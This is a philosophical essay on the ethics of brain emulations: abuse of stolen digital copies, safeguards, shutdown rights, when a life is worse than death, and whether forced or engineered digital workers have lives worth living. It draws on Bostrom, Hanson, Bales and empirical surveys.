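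People who want to punish somebody also need a victim who suffers. One of Caplan's readers imagined a religious group that obtains a copy of a man it considers a sinner and runs him in endless torment, to make sure that he goes to hell. Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* explores a similar idea. A government that had a dissident's scan could do the same to him, even if he had fled abroad. Other people might torture digital people simply because they enjoy it. Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, and that well-off digital actors could play the suffering characters instead. Some of the audience would presumably still want the suffering to be real.

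Someone could use a stolen scan for any of these purposes, or for blackmail, by threatening to torture the copy unless the original paid. Paying would offer little protection, because the victim could never be sure that the thief had kept no other copies. In war, the target could be a whole population. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an army that massacres humans destroys the economy it wanted, whereas an attacker who replaces a country's digital population leaves the hardware intact and takes over the country's output.

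Cost would limit some of this abuse. Torture seldom makes money, so torturers would have to pay for the computing themselves, while profitable firms could keep expanding. Suffering inflicted for its own sake would therefore probably be a small share of all digital experience, but in a large enough population that could still mean a great many victims.

### Does enough time make abuse certain?

A stored mind could last for thousands of years, and some people conclude that someone cruel will almost certainly capture one of its copies eventually. If the risk is *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one capture in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1% a year gives about a 63% chance over 1,000 years. But the result depends heavily on whether the risk ever falls.

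| Yearly risk of capture | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, never falling | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01%, never falling | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every century | 9.5% | 18% | 18% |

In the last row the chance never rises above about 18% however long she lives, because the later centuries add almost nothing. A long life makes capture inevitable only if civilisation never gets much better at protecting people. That may well happen, but it depends on politics and security, so we can't establish it by multiplying probabilities.

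Having more copies raises the risk, just as more years do. If a thousand operators each held one copy, and each copy had an independent 0.1% chance per year of falling into cruel hands, the chance of this happening to at least one copy within a year would be 63%. Someone who stores backups around the world to guard against permanent death also gives thieves more opportunities to steal a copy.

Digital people's speed could increase the danger by packing more upheavals into each calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their usual frequency but happened on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one human lifetime. Caplan calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything that biological humans own, the chance would be about 40% in a single calendar year, because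 so many generations would pass. Risks that depend on humans acting at human speed, such as a burglar breaking into a data centre, would not speed up in this way.

The same reasoning implies that a captive with any constant chance of rescue or escape is almost sure to get out eventually. But she may wait a long time, since a 1% chance each year means an average wait of a century. The argument also concerns whether any copy is ever held captive, not how most copies live. Out of a thousand copies, one might be a prisoner while 999 lived happily.

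### Institutions, inspectors and locks

Chomanski thinks that the ethics of creating emulations depends mainly on institutions and much less on individual creators' goodwill. He imagines a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child will have a good chance of a decent life, but it will carry Chomanski's hidden device, and only Balthasar will hold the remote control. Accepting would be morally permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but it might not be in a world of sadists, where laws wouldn't help because sadists would enforce them. Our world lies in between, so the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

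Ordinary people would also staff any agency that watched him. Chomanski expects interest groups to capture any body that licensed creators. He also considers an agency like child protection services, but cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing. There is little solid evidence that research ethics boards work, either. Democratic oversight would depend on voters who know little about most policies and might not care about emulations.

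Chomanski would rather let digital people choose who protects and governs them. If they earned an income, they could pay competing agencies to protect them and switch when one failed. Agencies would then have a reason to look for mistreated people, who would be potential customers. Digital people might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. This could work well for an emulation with savings and a connection to the outside world. It would do little for a stolen copy in somebody's basement, who has no money and doesn't know that agencies exist. Chomanski replies that secret projects would need staff and resources, and that agencies might detect them by their energy use. That is plausible for a laboratory, but less so for one victim on cheap hardware. Such a victim might get more help from an idea he proposes for emulated animals, letting outsiders sue on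 a victim's behalf and keep part of the damages.

Moving a digital person to a safer operator usually means copying her file. Unless the old operator erases his version, another copy of her remains under his control.

Bostrom and Shulman put more trust in inspection. They argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind that searches a machine, reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so anyone could check how it works. They also say creators should make only minds likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid making minds likely to be miserable even if those minds would approve. Together, these norms would rule out most of what a slave owner might want to do. But a government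 able to search every computer would have the kind of central power that Chomanski distrusts, and a cruel government could use it to find victims.

Bradley and Saad propose a method for preventing digital suffering called Access, Monitor, Prevent. It relies on the argument that a digital system that works the same way as a brain will have the same experiences. If that is right, engineers could learn which patterns of activity accompany suffering, watch for them and prevent them. The method suits emulations better than digital minds less like ours, because we already know a good deal about what human brains do in pain. It would help a careful operator avoid causing suffering by accident, but a torturer could use the same monitoring to check that his victim was suffering.

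Computer security might stop some of these people. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body, and adding encryption or tamper-resistant chips. Hanson believes that well-designed computers can be secure from theft and assault, and points to operating systems whose central code has a mathematical proof of security. Caplan disagrees. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that much of the overall risk depends on computer security, though they are discussing danger to the world rather than abuse of emulations. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but expect it to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily steal that time. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software,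 but say that openness could be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

Encryption that keeps thieves from reaching a digital person also keeps inspectors from finding out whether her operator is abusing her. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. So it matters a great deal who holds the keys, because encryption can't protect her from an operator who has them.

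### What recent legislation would mean for emulations

Legislators have begun to consider whether AI should have legal status, mostly in order to rule it out. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient under state law and prevent them from becoming legal persons. It defines AI broadly enough to include software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions such as learning and problem solving. Read literally, that seems to include an emulation of a human brain, although the bill has no separate rule for scanned humans. A lawyer for an emulation could argue that it is the same legal person as the human whose brain was scanned, but the operator could easily reply that it fits the bill's definition of AI.

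Denying someone legal personhood doesn't by itself make it legal to torture her. Animals aren't legal persons either, and cruelty laws still protect many of them. Declaring that she can't feel anything would be more damaging, because it would undercut the reason for such laws even if the evidence suggested she could. Bostrom and Shulman recommend nearly the opposite principle, that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither the material they run on nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status.

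### A guaranteed way out

Someone who arranges to have her brain preserved could ask for an out-clause, a term in the agreement that lets her end her life if she wakes up and finds it unbearable. This would record her wishes while she could still state them. Without it, a well-meaning operator might keep her running for years, believing she would adjust, or hesitate to switch her off for fear of a murder charge.

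A contract clause wouldn't stop an operator who ignored it. The company that signed the contract might have gone bankrupt a century earlier, and someone who stole the uploaded person's file would never have agreed to it. She couldn't sue from inside a simulation that the operator controlled, and if she invoked the clause, he could restore her to a state from before she thought of it. Chomanski suggests that people could hire protection agencies before their brains are scanned, which would give someone outside the simulation a reason to check on them. But the agency would have to still be in business and know where she was.

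A law could go further and guarantee every digital person the right to shut herself down. She would need a switch that the operator couldn't disable, perhaps in the tamper-resistant hardware that Sandberg has in mind. The right would also have to cover her backups, or the operator could restart her from yesterday's file. But a switch that erased every copy would let one desperate copy kill all the others, even the happy ones. A sensible rule might let each copy shut herself down and forbid anyone to restart her from a backup without the consent of a trusted outsider.

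Even a perfect switch could be abused. An employer who wanted to get rid of an expensive worker could make her miserable until she used it, or tell her that her family had died. Delays and independent interviews would reduce that danger, but they would also keep someone in agony for longer. An operator who built his own hardware could also leave the switch out, so she might do better to protect her file before anyone ran it. She could encrypt it and divide the key among several trustees in different countries, so that no single operator could start her alone. But once the trustees agreed to unlock the file, whoever ran her would have a readable copy.

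## When is a life worse than death?

Being able to end her life matters to a digital person only if that life could become worse than death. People who use that phrase may mean that a life is dreadful or that it should never have begun, but they compare it with death only if they mean that the person living it would be better off dying now.

### Starting, continuing and having had

A life is worth starting if its prospects for the person who would live it are good enough to justify creating it. It is worth continuing if the rest of it would be better for the person than dying now. It is worth having had if, as a whole, it was good for the person who lived it.

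A life can be worth continuing even if the next ten years of it will be bad. Suppose we score each year by how good or bad it is for the person, then add up the scores. If a digital person spends ten years with a cruel operator at −2 a year, and then someone rescues her and she lives for another thirty years at +1 a year, her total is −20 + 30 = +10. If she had died on the day of the rescue, it would have been −20. So her life was worth continuing even on her first day of captivity.

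| Her life | Whole life | What remains when her luck changes | Total if she dies at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at −2, then thirty at +1 | +10 | +30 | −20 |
| Twenty years at −2, then thirty at +1 | −10 | +30 | −40 |
| Thirty years at +1, then ten at −2 | +10 | −20 | +30 |

The woman who suffers for twenty years has a life that wasn't worth having had, but on the day she is rescued it is well worth continuing, because dying wouldn't undo them. The woman whose bad years come last has a life worth having had, but after year thirty it is no longer worth continuing.

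A life can also turn out to be worth living even though it wasn't worth starting, because whoever starts it has to go by the odds. An operator who runs a damaged scan with a 90% chance of producing a person in agony is reckless, even if that person ends up happy.

Some philosophers set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, quotes an example from David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm. Most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, yet many of them think it better not to create someone who will lack one. Bayne replies that the standard should be the same in both cases, roughly that the good in a life makes up for the bad. He suspects that people confuse being unlucky to be born without a limb with being unlucky to be born at all. I find this persuasive for the limb, at least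 as an account of what the person herself could reasonably regret.

Bayne has more trouble with a case from Saul Smilansky. A concentration camp survivor, near the end of his life, feels that his life was worthwhile but also thinks it might have been preferable never to have been born. Bayne doesn't see how anyone could consistently hold both attitudes towards the same whole life. The survivor may mean that the years since the war have been good, but not good enough to make up for what came before. That would put him in the table's middle row.

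Consent raises a separate problem. Seana Shiffrin, whom Bayne also discusses, argues that parents impose serious burdens on a child who never agreed to them, and not to save the child from anything worse. Bayne answers that parents can ask whether they would consent in the child's place. An operator wouldn't have to guess, because he could ask the person whose brain he scanned. If she said no and he ran a copy anyway, the copy could resent being started and still want to go on living.

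David Heyd rejects the idea that creating someone can be good or bad for her, because she has no earlier or alternative state to compare with her existence. McMahan (2012) argues in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People’s Lives* that a life well worth living is still a benefit, one that doesn't depend on comparison. This dispute matters less once a digital person is running, because someone then exists whose future can go well or badly.

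### Problems with adding up the years

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen work out what adding up welfare would imply for people who upload their minds and live for a very long time. One result is that however long a wonderful life is, a barely good life would be better if it lasted long enough. They defend this in two steps. First, adding a long stretch of barely good years to a life doesn't seem to make it worse. Second, evening out the quality of all the years while slightly raising the average seems to make it better. If both steps are right, the resulting life is better than the original, even though it is barely worth living throughout.

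Averaging the years avoids this result but leads to a worse one. If a life has ten years at +10, adding one year at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten years at +1 lowers it to 5.5. Someone who went by averages would have to choose the bad year over the ten good ones.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider giving future years less weight as a person's psychology changes. If someone keeps 99% of her psychology each year, and these fractions multiply, a year worth −1 a century from now counts as only about −0.37 for her today. Even an endless series of such years would add up to only −99. This may be a sensible way for her to plan, but it doesn't lessen the pain of whoever is suffering in year 10,000.

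Simply adding up the good and bad in a life also assumes that enough good can make up for any amount of bad. Many people doubt this when the bad is torture. Adding works well enough for milder cases, as long as nobody treats the numbers as measurements.

### The trap

Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed freezing the dead for later revival, thought customers had nothing to lose. At worst they would stay dead, and anyone who disliked the future could choose to die. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, objects that a revived person might not have that choice. He calls a life a Trap Situation if it has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. One of his examples is a prisoner whose captors are slowly torturing him to death.

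Another example concerns a digital person whom a company runs in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed. She finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company makes money from its residents and won't let them terminate themselves. It keeps the world going for 50 calendar years, which she experiences as 500,000. If we score the tedium at only −0.01 per experienced year, the total is −5,000, the same as for 2,500 years with the cruel operator. Story points out that the company need not be greedy, because a ban on suicide might be a sound policy that protects nearly all the residents and still traps one unusual person.

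A person is in a trap only if both parts of the definition apply. The enslaved accountant, whose captors make her keep their books, may be unable to end her life, but she isn't in a trap, because she has good evenings and friends. Someone whose life is unbearable now isn't in a trap either unless it has *permanently* ceased to be worth living. The woman who is rescued after ten years was never in one, though she may have felt that she was the whole time, since despair makes it very hard to judge what is permanent.

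Making up for the bad years would be harder still for a digital person. If her yearly chance of rescue is 1%, she would wait a century on average. At −2 a year, that comes to −200, and she would then need more than 200 years at +1 to make up for it. No biological human could live that long, but she might, because she has no natural lifespan, which is also what makes her trap so frightening.

### What makes her days good or bad

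To score a year, we need a view about what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only how the life feels to the person living it. The accountant's work is dull but her evenings are pleasant, so a hedonist might give her year a small positive score. Being a slave doesn't lower that score unless it makes her feel worse.

Desire theorists judge her life by how far she gets what she wants. She badly wants to leave and can't, but she also wants to beat a certain opponent at chess and find out how his escape plan turns out. How good her life is on this view depends on how much these things matter to her compared with her freedom, and two copies of her might come to weigh them differently.

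Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists vary but often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. The accountant has friends and books but no freedom, and her achievements are limited to keeping someone else's accounts. Smuts (2013) takes this approach in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, where he says that a life is worth living if it is high in objective goods and low in objective bads.

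Now suppose the firm saves computing power by deleting the other copies and replacing them with scripted characters that play chess just as well, and she never finds out. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing. A desire theorist would say she has lost a great deal because she wanted real friends, and an objective-list theorist would agree because a scripted character can't be a friend. If her evenings with the other copies were what made her life worth continuing, the hedonist would disagree with the other two about whether it still is.

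The disagreement shrinks if the firm keeps her in severe pain all day. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observe that people who suffer enormously probably also have few of their wishes satisfied and few of the things on an objective list. She can't concentrate on a book, and her strongest wish, for the pain to stop, is unmet.

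But the theories could still give different answers. If she wants above all to survive and testify against the firm, and one day will, a desire theorist could say that her life is worth continuing through all of it. For a hedonist, that would depend on how many good years she gets afterwards. An objective-list theorist who prized achievement might say that she should go on even if she no longer wanted to. That implication seems to me a good reason to put freedom from agony near the top of any list.

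### What is bad about death

Story says in a footnote that every major view of death's badness allows for fates worse than death, meaning that when life becomes bad enough, death is either not bad at all or less bad than continuing to live. He names four kinds of view without arguing for the claim in each case, and they don't all support it equally well.

Deprivation theorists, such as Thomas Nagel, think death is bad because it takes away good life. Leak describes how they compare what happens if someone goes on living as expected from a given moment with what happens if she dies then. Death is worse for her by 30 if the rest of her life would come to +30, and better for her by 20 if it would come to −20. Story is plainly right about this view.

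Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist. An Epicurean can therefore say that agony is bad for a digital prisoner and that death would not be. This fits Story's wording, but it doesn't imply that the prisoner would be better off dead. As Bayne explains, Epicureans think that death can't benefit anyone either, since the dead have no level of welfare to compare with that of the living. So a strict Epicurean can't call any life worse for someone than death. Few philosophers are Epicureans, partly because the view also implies that a happy digital person loses nothing when someone painlessly deletes her.

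Other philosophers think that annihilation is bad in itself, on top of preventing any good life that would have followed. Bayne mentions Frances Kamm's idea that death is an insult to someone who already exists, though he doubts that the insult should count for much. Suppose it counts for −50. Ten more years at −2 a year would total −20, which is bad but not worse than death, while thirty would total −60 and be worse. Story's claim holds for any finite number in place of −50, but not for someone who thinks that nothing could be as bad as ceasing to exist.

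Bernard Williams argued that death is bad because it frustrates what he called categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, like wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. Other desires, like wanting dinner, depend on our being alive anyway. In *The Makropulos Case*, he discusses a character in a play who has been 42 for three hundred years. She has run out of categorical desires, everything bores her, and she finally refuses the elixir that keeps her young. Williams thought any of us would end up like her if we lived long enough.

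Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt it. They cite the philosopher Larry Temkin, who complains that he has played his favourite rock records so often that he no longer enjoys them much, and they advise him to try new music. Story's digital resident can do that only if the company provides it.

On Williams's view, a life can be worse than death if pain destroys a person's categorical desires or outweighs them. The case is harder if a prisoner in agony still longs to see her daughter. I think it matters whether she ever will. If the operator is certain to keep them apart, staying alive won't give her what she wants, and the longing adds to her suffering. If there is a real chance, she has something to live for that a hedonist could fail to count.

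### How people judge such states

Health economists have been trying for decades to measure when people think a state is worse than death, because health services want to compare treatments for very different conditions. In their usual method, the time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in some poorer state of health. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. In an example from *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, someone is indifferent between six healthy years and ten years with chronic back pain, so the back pain scores 0.6.

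This method can't produce values below zero, because nobody can offer less than no time at all. So if someone says they would rather die than live in the state, the interviewer changes the question. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes the new choice as one between dying at once and living for 10 − *x* years in the state, followed by *x* years in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until the person finds the two options equally good. The good years then make up for the bad ones, so each bad year is worth −*x*/(10 − *x*). Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a value of −1. Someone who needs nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three months in the state gives it −39.

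A few answers like that can dominate an average, so researchers rescale them or set a minimum. The Canadian researchers rescaled negative answers so that none fell below −0.975. In *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, 38% of the people interviewed preferred death to the worst state on a standard health questionnaire, and the state's average score was −1.6. When the researchers raised every answer below −1 to −1, the average became 0.05, so the state no longer counted as worse than death.

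A newer method adds healthy years to the start of both imaginary lives, so that people have more to give up. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes how early versions confused people and produced inconsistent answers, so researchers now use the method only for states that someone already considers worse than death. Even then, the negative scores hardly change as the states get more severe, so researchers can learn from them that some people would refuse a state, but very little about how bad those people think it is.

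The wording of the question also affects the results. In *Does context matter?*, the share of health states that came out worse than death in Britain rose from 12.2% to 24.6% when the question described someone with three months to live and limited support. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, question whether the scale needs a zero at "dead". A health service might manage without that zero, but it is the only part of the scale that bears on whether a life is worse than death.

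Judgments that a state is worse than death are mostly guesses by people who have never been in it. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. These patients were predicting how they would feel, and people who live with severe disabilities often answer very differently.

### The locked-in survey

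People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and, at least at first, unable to speak. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In 2008, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition (*A survey on self-assessed well-being*, 2011). They asked each person to rate their life from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever had, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in.

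Ninety-one people replied, and 65 answered fully enough to include. Of these, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. But 58% said they wouldn't want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and so did about half of the happy group. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the happy group's answers harder to interpret, though not wanting to be revived is different from wanting to die now.

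The unhappiest people may have been the least likely to reply. The people the researchers left out because of missing answers had more pain than the rest. The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone whose answers are missing was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Respondents also needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have made some of them reluctant to complain. People who had been locked in for longer were happier, perhaps because they had adapted or because unhappy people died sooner.

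Later studies make it more plausible that people adapt to locked-in syndrome. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 people for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, though only those who survived could answer a second time. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) notes that locked-in people rate their lives more highly than relatives and carers assume.

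Bruno and colleagues conclude that doctors should tell newly locked-in people who wish to die that they have a high chance of regaining a happy life, and should propose waiting until their well-being has settled, which can take up to a year. Even a rating of −5 means only that things are as bad as they have ever been, not that life is worse than death. Many people are glad to have lived through the worst period of their lives.

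### What this tells us about digital lives

Outsiders' answers are most useful as a record of what people would refuse in advance, which would matter to anyone negotiating the terms of her own brain scan. But the interviewers asked about years of illness, and nobody knows how people would value 500,000 years of tedium or a century of nightly resets. If scores stop at −1, both would probably score about the same as a very bad illness.

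Locked-in people know what their own lives are like, so their answers are much better evidence that people can adapt to a drastic loss of freedom. But most of them had homes and partners, and nobody was keeping them paralysed on purpose. A digital captive might never get used to a captor, who could also deny her the time to adapt by resetting her every night.

Bruno and colleagues worried that a helper's presence might have influenced people's answers. An operator could distort a digital person's answers much more by punishing her for complaining, editing her until she was satisfied, or asking a hundred copies and publishing the one cheerful reply. We could trust her answer far more once she was out of his reach with her memories intact, but the people he treated worst might be the least likely to reach that position.

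## Could a digital person forced to work have a life worth living?

Most digital people who had to work all their lives would probably want to stay alive. Robin Hanson treats that wish as good evidence that their lives would be worth living. His critics reply that firms would copy people who strongly want to live, so the copies would want to stay alive however bad their lives were.

### Hanson's case for poor but contented workers

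In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer running as software who must decide whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start with nothing and have to support herself. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on a contract lawyer's pay. Each new copy competes for the same work, so pay falls until no one able to do the job would agree to be copied again at that wage. By then, copies of a single person might be doing much of the world's contract law.

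This seems to guarantee decent lives at any wage, because a copy is made only after someone with the same mind has judged that the copy's life would be worthwhile. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects most wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, and the working day to last perhaps 12 subjective hours. But he says these workers need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and would usually have a right to suicide. He also thinks that productive people tend to be happier. Most humans who ever lived wanted to live, even though they were about as poor as these workers would be.

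On Econlib, Caplan asked whether middle-class American parents would feel better about their child living on subsistence wages after hearing that nearly all our ancestors did. He thought they would feel worse. According to the surveys in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), people who are poor now don't romanticise poverty either. This is a good reason not to call such a life comfortable, but someone can rate her life badly and still have good reason to go on living.

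Hanson's argument works much better for poor workers than for enslaved ones. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, someone who appears to be Hanson wrote that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave. That is true, so the lives of free poor people are weak evidence about the lives of slaves. Hanson's lawyer agreed to be copied, and she can end her life if it is worse than she expected. A slave may not have agreed to be copied and may be unable to end her life, and her owner can bring back the pain and exhaustion whenever he finds them useful.

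### Would unhappy people want to live?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, worried about what he called "unhappy life-loving uploads". Competition would favour people who want to live and will work for almost nothing, and someone can meet both conditions without being happy.

Hanson answered that Armstrong must think most animals and humans in history had lives not worth living, and would prefer that they had never existed. Armstrong said he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. He wanted a future with more freedom and fun, and would gladly accept a world without anyone like himself if that avoided Hanson's scenario. When another reader pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life today, Hanson said it would add trillions of worthwhile lives to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him.

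Part of this dispute is about whether it is good to create more people if their lives are worth living. Armstrong's worry about selection is more basic, because it casts doubt on whether their lives would be worth living. Hanson's account supports the worry. He expects falling wages to select capable people "who value life even when life is hard", and investors to look for the people with the most extreme and pliable values. One woman might accept a tiny wage for her copies because she enjoys a simple life, and another because she is terrified of death or doesn't care what happens to a copy. An investor has no reason to care about her motive, as long as she repays the loan.

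Honest mistakes could also lead to copies whose lives are not worth living. Suppose a thousand lawyers each estimate the lowest income on which a copy's life would be worth living. Their estimates are right on average, but many are too high or too low. The lawyer with the lowest estimate will have the most copies, and she is also the most likely to have guessed too low. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse when the highest bidder at an auction has overvalued what she bought.

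A wish to live is weaker evidence of a good life when more people with bad lives share it. Suppose we know nothing about a stranger and give her a 50% chance of having a good life. If 98% of people with good lives want to go on living, and so do 50% of people with bad lives, then learning that she wants to live raises the chance that her life is good to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66%. Now suppose firms copy only people who want to live under almost any conditions. Both percentages are then close to 100%, and the chance stays at about 50%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies with others. If workers would want to live whether or not their lives were good, their wish to live is not evidence either way.

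Evolution selected humans for wanting to live too, which also weakens Hanson's appeal to the poor of past centuries. The appeal still has some force, because people can usually tell us more than that they want to live. A translator who joined the online discussion couldn't say whether the good had outweighed the bad over 56 years, and would have asked anyone planning to create another such life why on earth they wanted to. But the translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and wasn't ready to die. These are good reasons to continue a life, even for someone who isn't sure it was worth starting.

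### Wanting without liking

Experiments on animals show that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly different systems in the brain. Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain areas that drive them to seek rewards. The rats would have starved with food in front of them, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

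In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge gave rats a metal rod that delivered an electric shock. When the rats approached it, the researchers used light to activate cells in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion and motivation. Some of the rats came to want the rod even though it hurt them, and kept going back to touch it.

A faithful emulation of a human brain would include the same systems for wanting and enjoyment. An operator who learned to strengthen only the wanting could produce a worker who felt driven to return to her desk every morning but enjoyed nothing she did there. She might be just as determined to stay alive. According to hedonism, neither urge would make her life better.

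These experiments don't show that people's wish to live is usually of this kind. The rats wanted a rod, whereas a person can normally say what she wants to live for, and we can check whether she enjoys it. Desire theorists would also give some weight to the wish itself, though many exclude cravings that a person would rather not have. An inspector could look for signs of pleasure in a digital person's simulated brain as well as ask whether she wants to go on living. Checking for pleasure would help with the workers whom selection has made least able to imagine wanting to stop.

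Competition might make digital workers happy as well as keen, but Bostrom isn't sure, according to *Superintelligence 18*. Firms would probably choose people who like working, and digital workers would escape some present causes of misery, such as injury. But a lot depends on whether happiness helps people work harder. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expected firms to turn emulations into drugged, "lobotomized" workers who never thought about anything but their task.

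Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander more or less as they are, since he has a demanding full-time job and still finds time to write long essays. Taking breaks makes people more productive, and letting their minds wander helps them notice problems they would otherwise miss. This is a good argument that skilled work needs something close to a whole human being. But people can do skilled work while miserable, and Alexander, unlike a forced worker, can stop writing essays whenever he likes. Hanson also says he can't offer long-term assurances. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing intelligent and complex organisation while gradually eliminating the kinds of being we care about.

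### Is it wrong to create someone who enjoys serving?

An operator might try to avoid all these problems by making sure that his workers really are happy. This is engineered contentment, which he would produce by choosing or editing their minds. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, asks whether it would be wrong to create such servants even in the best case. His imagined servants are artificial minds about as sophisticated as ours. They come into existence wanting to serve us and wanting nothing else. They enjoy it, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time, though they never will. His argument goes like this:

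1. To be autonomous is to govern yourself, and whether you do so depends partly on how other people stand towards you. We can't explain what a slave lacks without mentioning the slaveholder.
2. It also depends on how you came to be the way you are. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not. Their dean hypnotises Beth until her mind closely resembles Ann's. Only Ann still seems to be running her own life.
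3. Autonomy requires self-respect. A woman described by Thomas Hill wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She doesn't seem to recognise that she matters too. The imagined servants would be more servile than she is, because they want to cook only because someone else wants to eat.
4. Autonomy also requires that your desires didn't come from an illegitimate influence. For Mele, an influence is illegitimate if it implants a desire so deeply that you can't get rid of it. Bales prefers to say that it is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for you as an agent, as when a creator directs all your aims towards satisfying his own.
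5. Willing servants lack self-respect, and their desires come from an illegitimate influence, so anyone who creates them impairs their autonomy.
6. Autonomy is a central part of a good life. We therefore have a strong reason, though not always a decisive one, against creating willing servants.

The third step is the weakest. Some nuns and carers organise their whole lives around what someone else wants, and few of us would say they lack self-respect. Bales could answer that they chose this life themselves and could give it up. That seems right, but then the objection to willing servants rests mostly on where their desires came from.

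Steve Petersen, whom Bales discusses, defends willing servitude. People bred labradors to enjoy fetching, partly because this was useful to hunters, and hardly anyone thinks the dogs are victims. He argues that if a servant loves the work and would otherwise never have existed, it is hard to say how its creation harmed it. Petersen also distrusts our gut reactions to such cases, because gut reactions have often been wrong. Bales replies that a labrador wants plenty of things that have nothing to do with us, and often wants to keep fetching long after its owner wants to stop. He suggests that enjoying one's own servitude could be a further harm, because joy is the wrong response to it. Both men admit that they may be mistaken, and Bales worries that autonomy might matter only because of something specific to human psychology or culture.

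That worry largely disappears when the servant is a human emulation, but other parts of the argument also change. A scanned adult has decades of wishes that have nothing to do with the operator. If the operator edits her until she wants only to serve him, he has done to her what the dean did to Beth. Bales sets such brainwashing aside as a separate problem, which looks like the worse one. If the operator instead searches thousands of scans for somebody docile, he hasn't changed anyone's desires. Her docility comes from her temperament and upbringing, and his interests explain only why he started running her. Bales's argument therefore counts much more clearly against the edit than against the search.

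The argument also concerns only whether to create willing servants, and Bales says he isn't asking how we should treat them once they exist. Someone could accept every step and still think that deleting a happy servant would be a terrible thing to do to her.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

A person can come to accept a bad life without anyone editing her. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe what philosophers now call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they think they can get.

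The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes contentment a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing. For example, he cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only about 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with close to half of the widowers. Sen's explanation was that the widows had learned to expect very little.

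Yet adapting to what we can't change is often sensible. Many of the locked-in patients in the French survey had come to value lives they would once have dreaded, and it would be insulting to tell them they were deceiving themselves. A digital worker who has stopped thinking about escape may likewise have made a good life out of what was left, or she may have stopped because thinking about it hurt too much.

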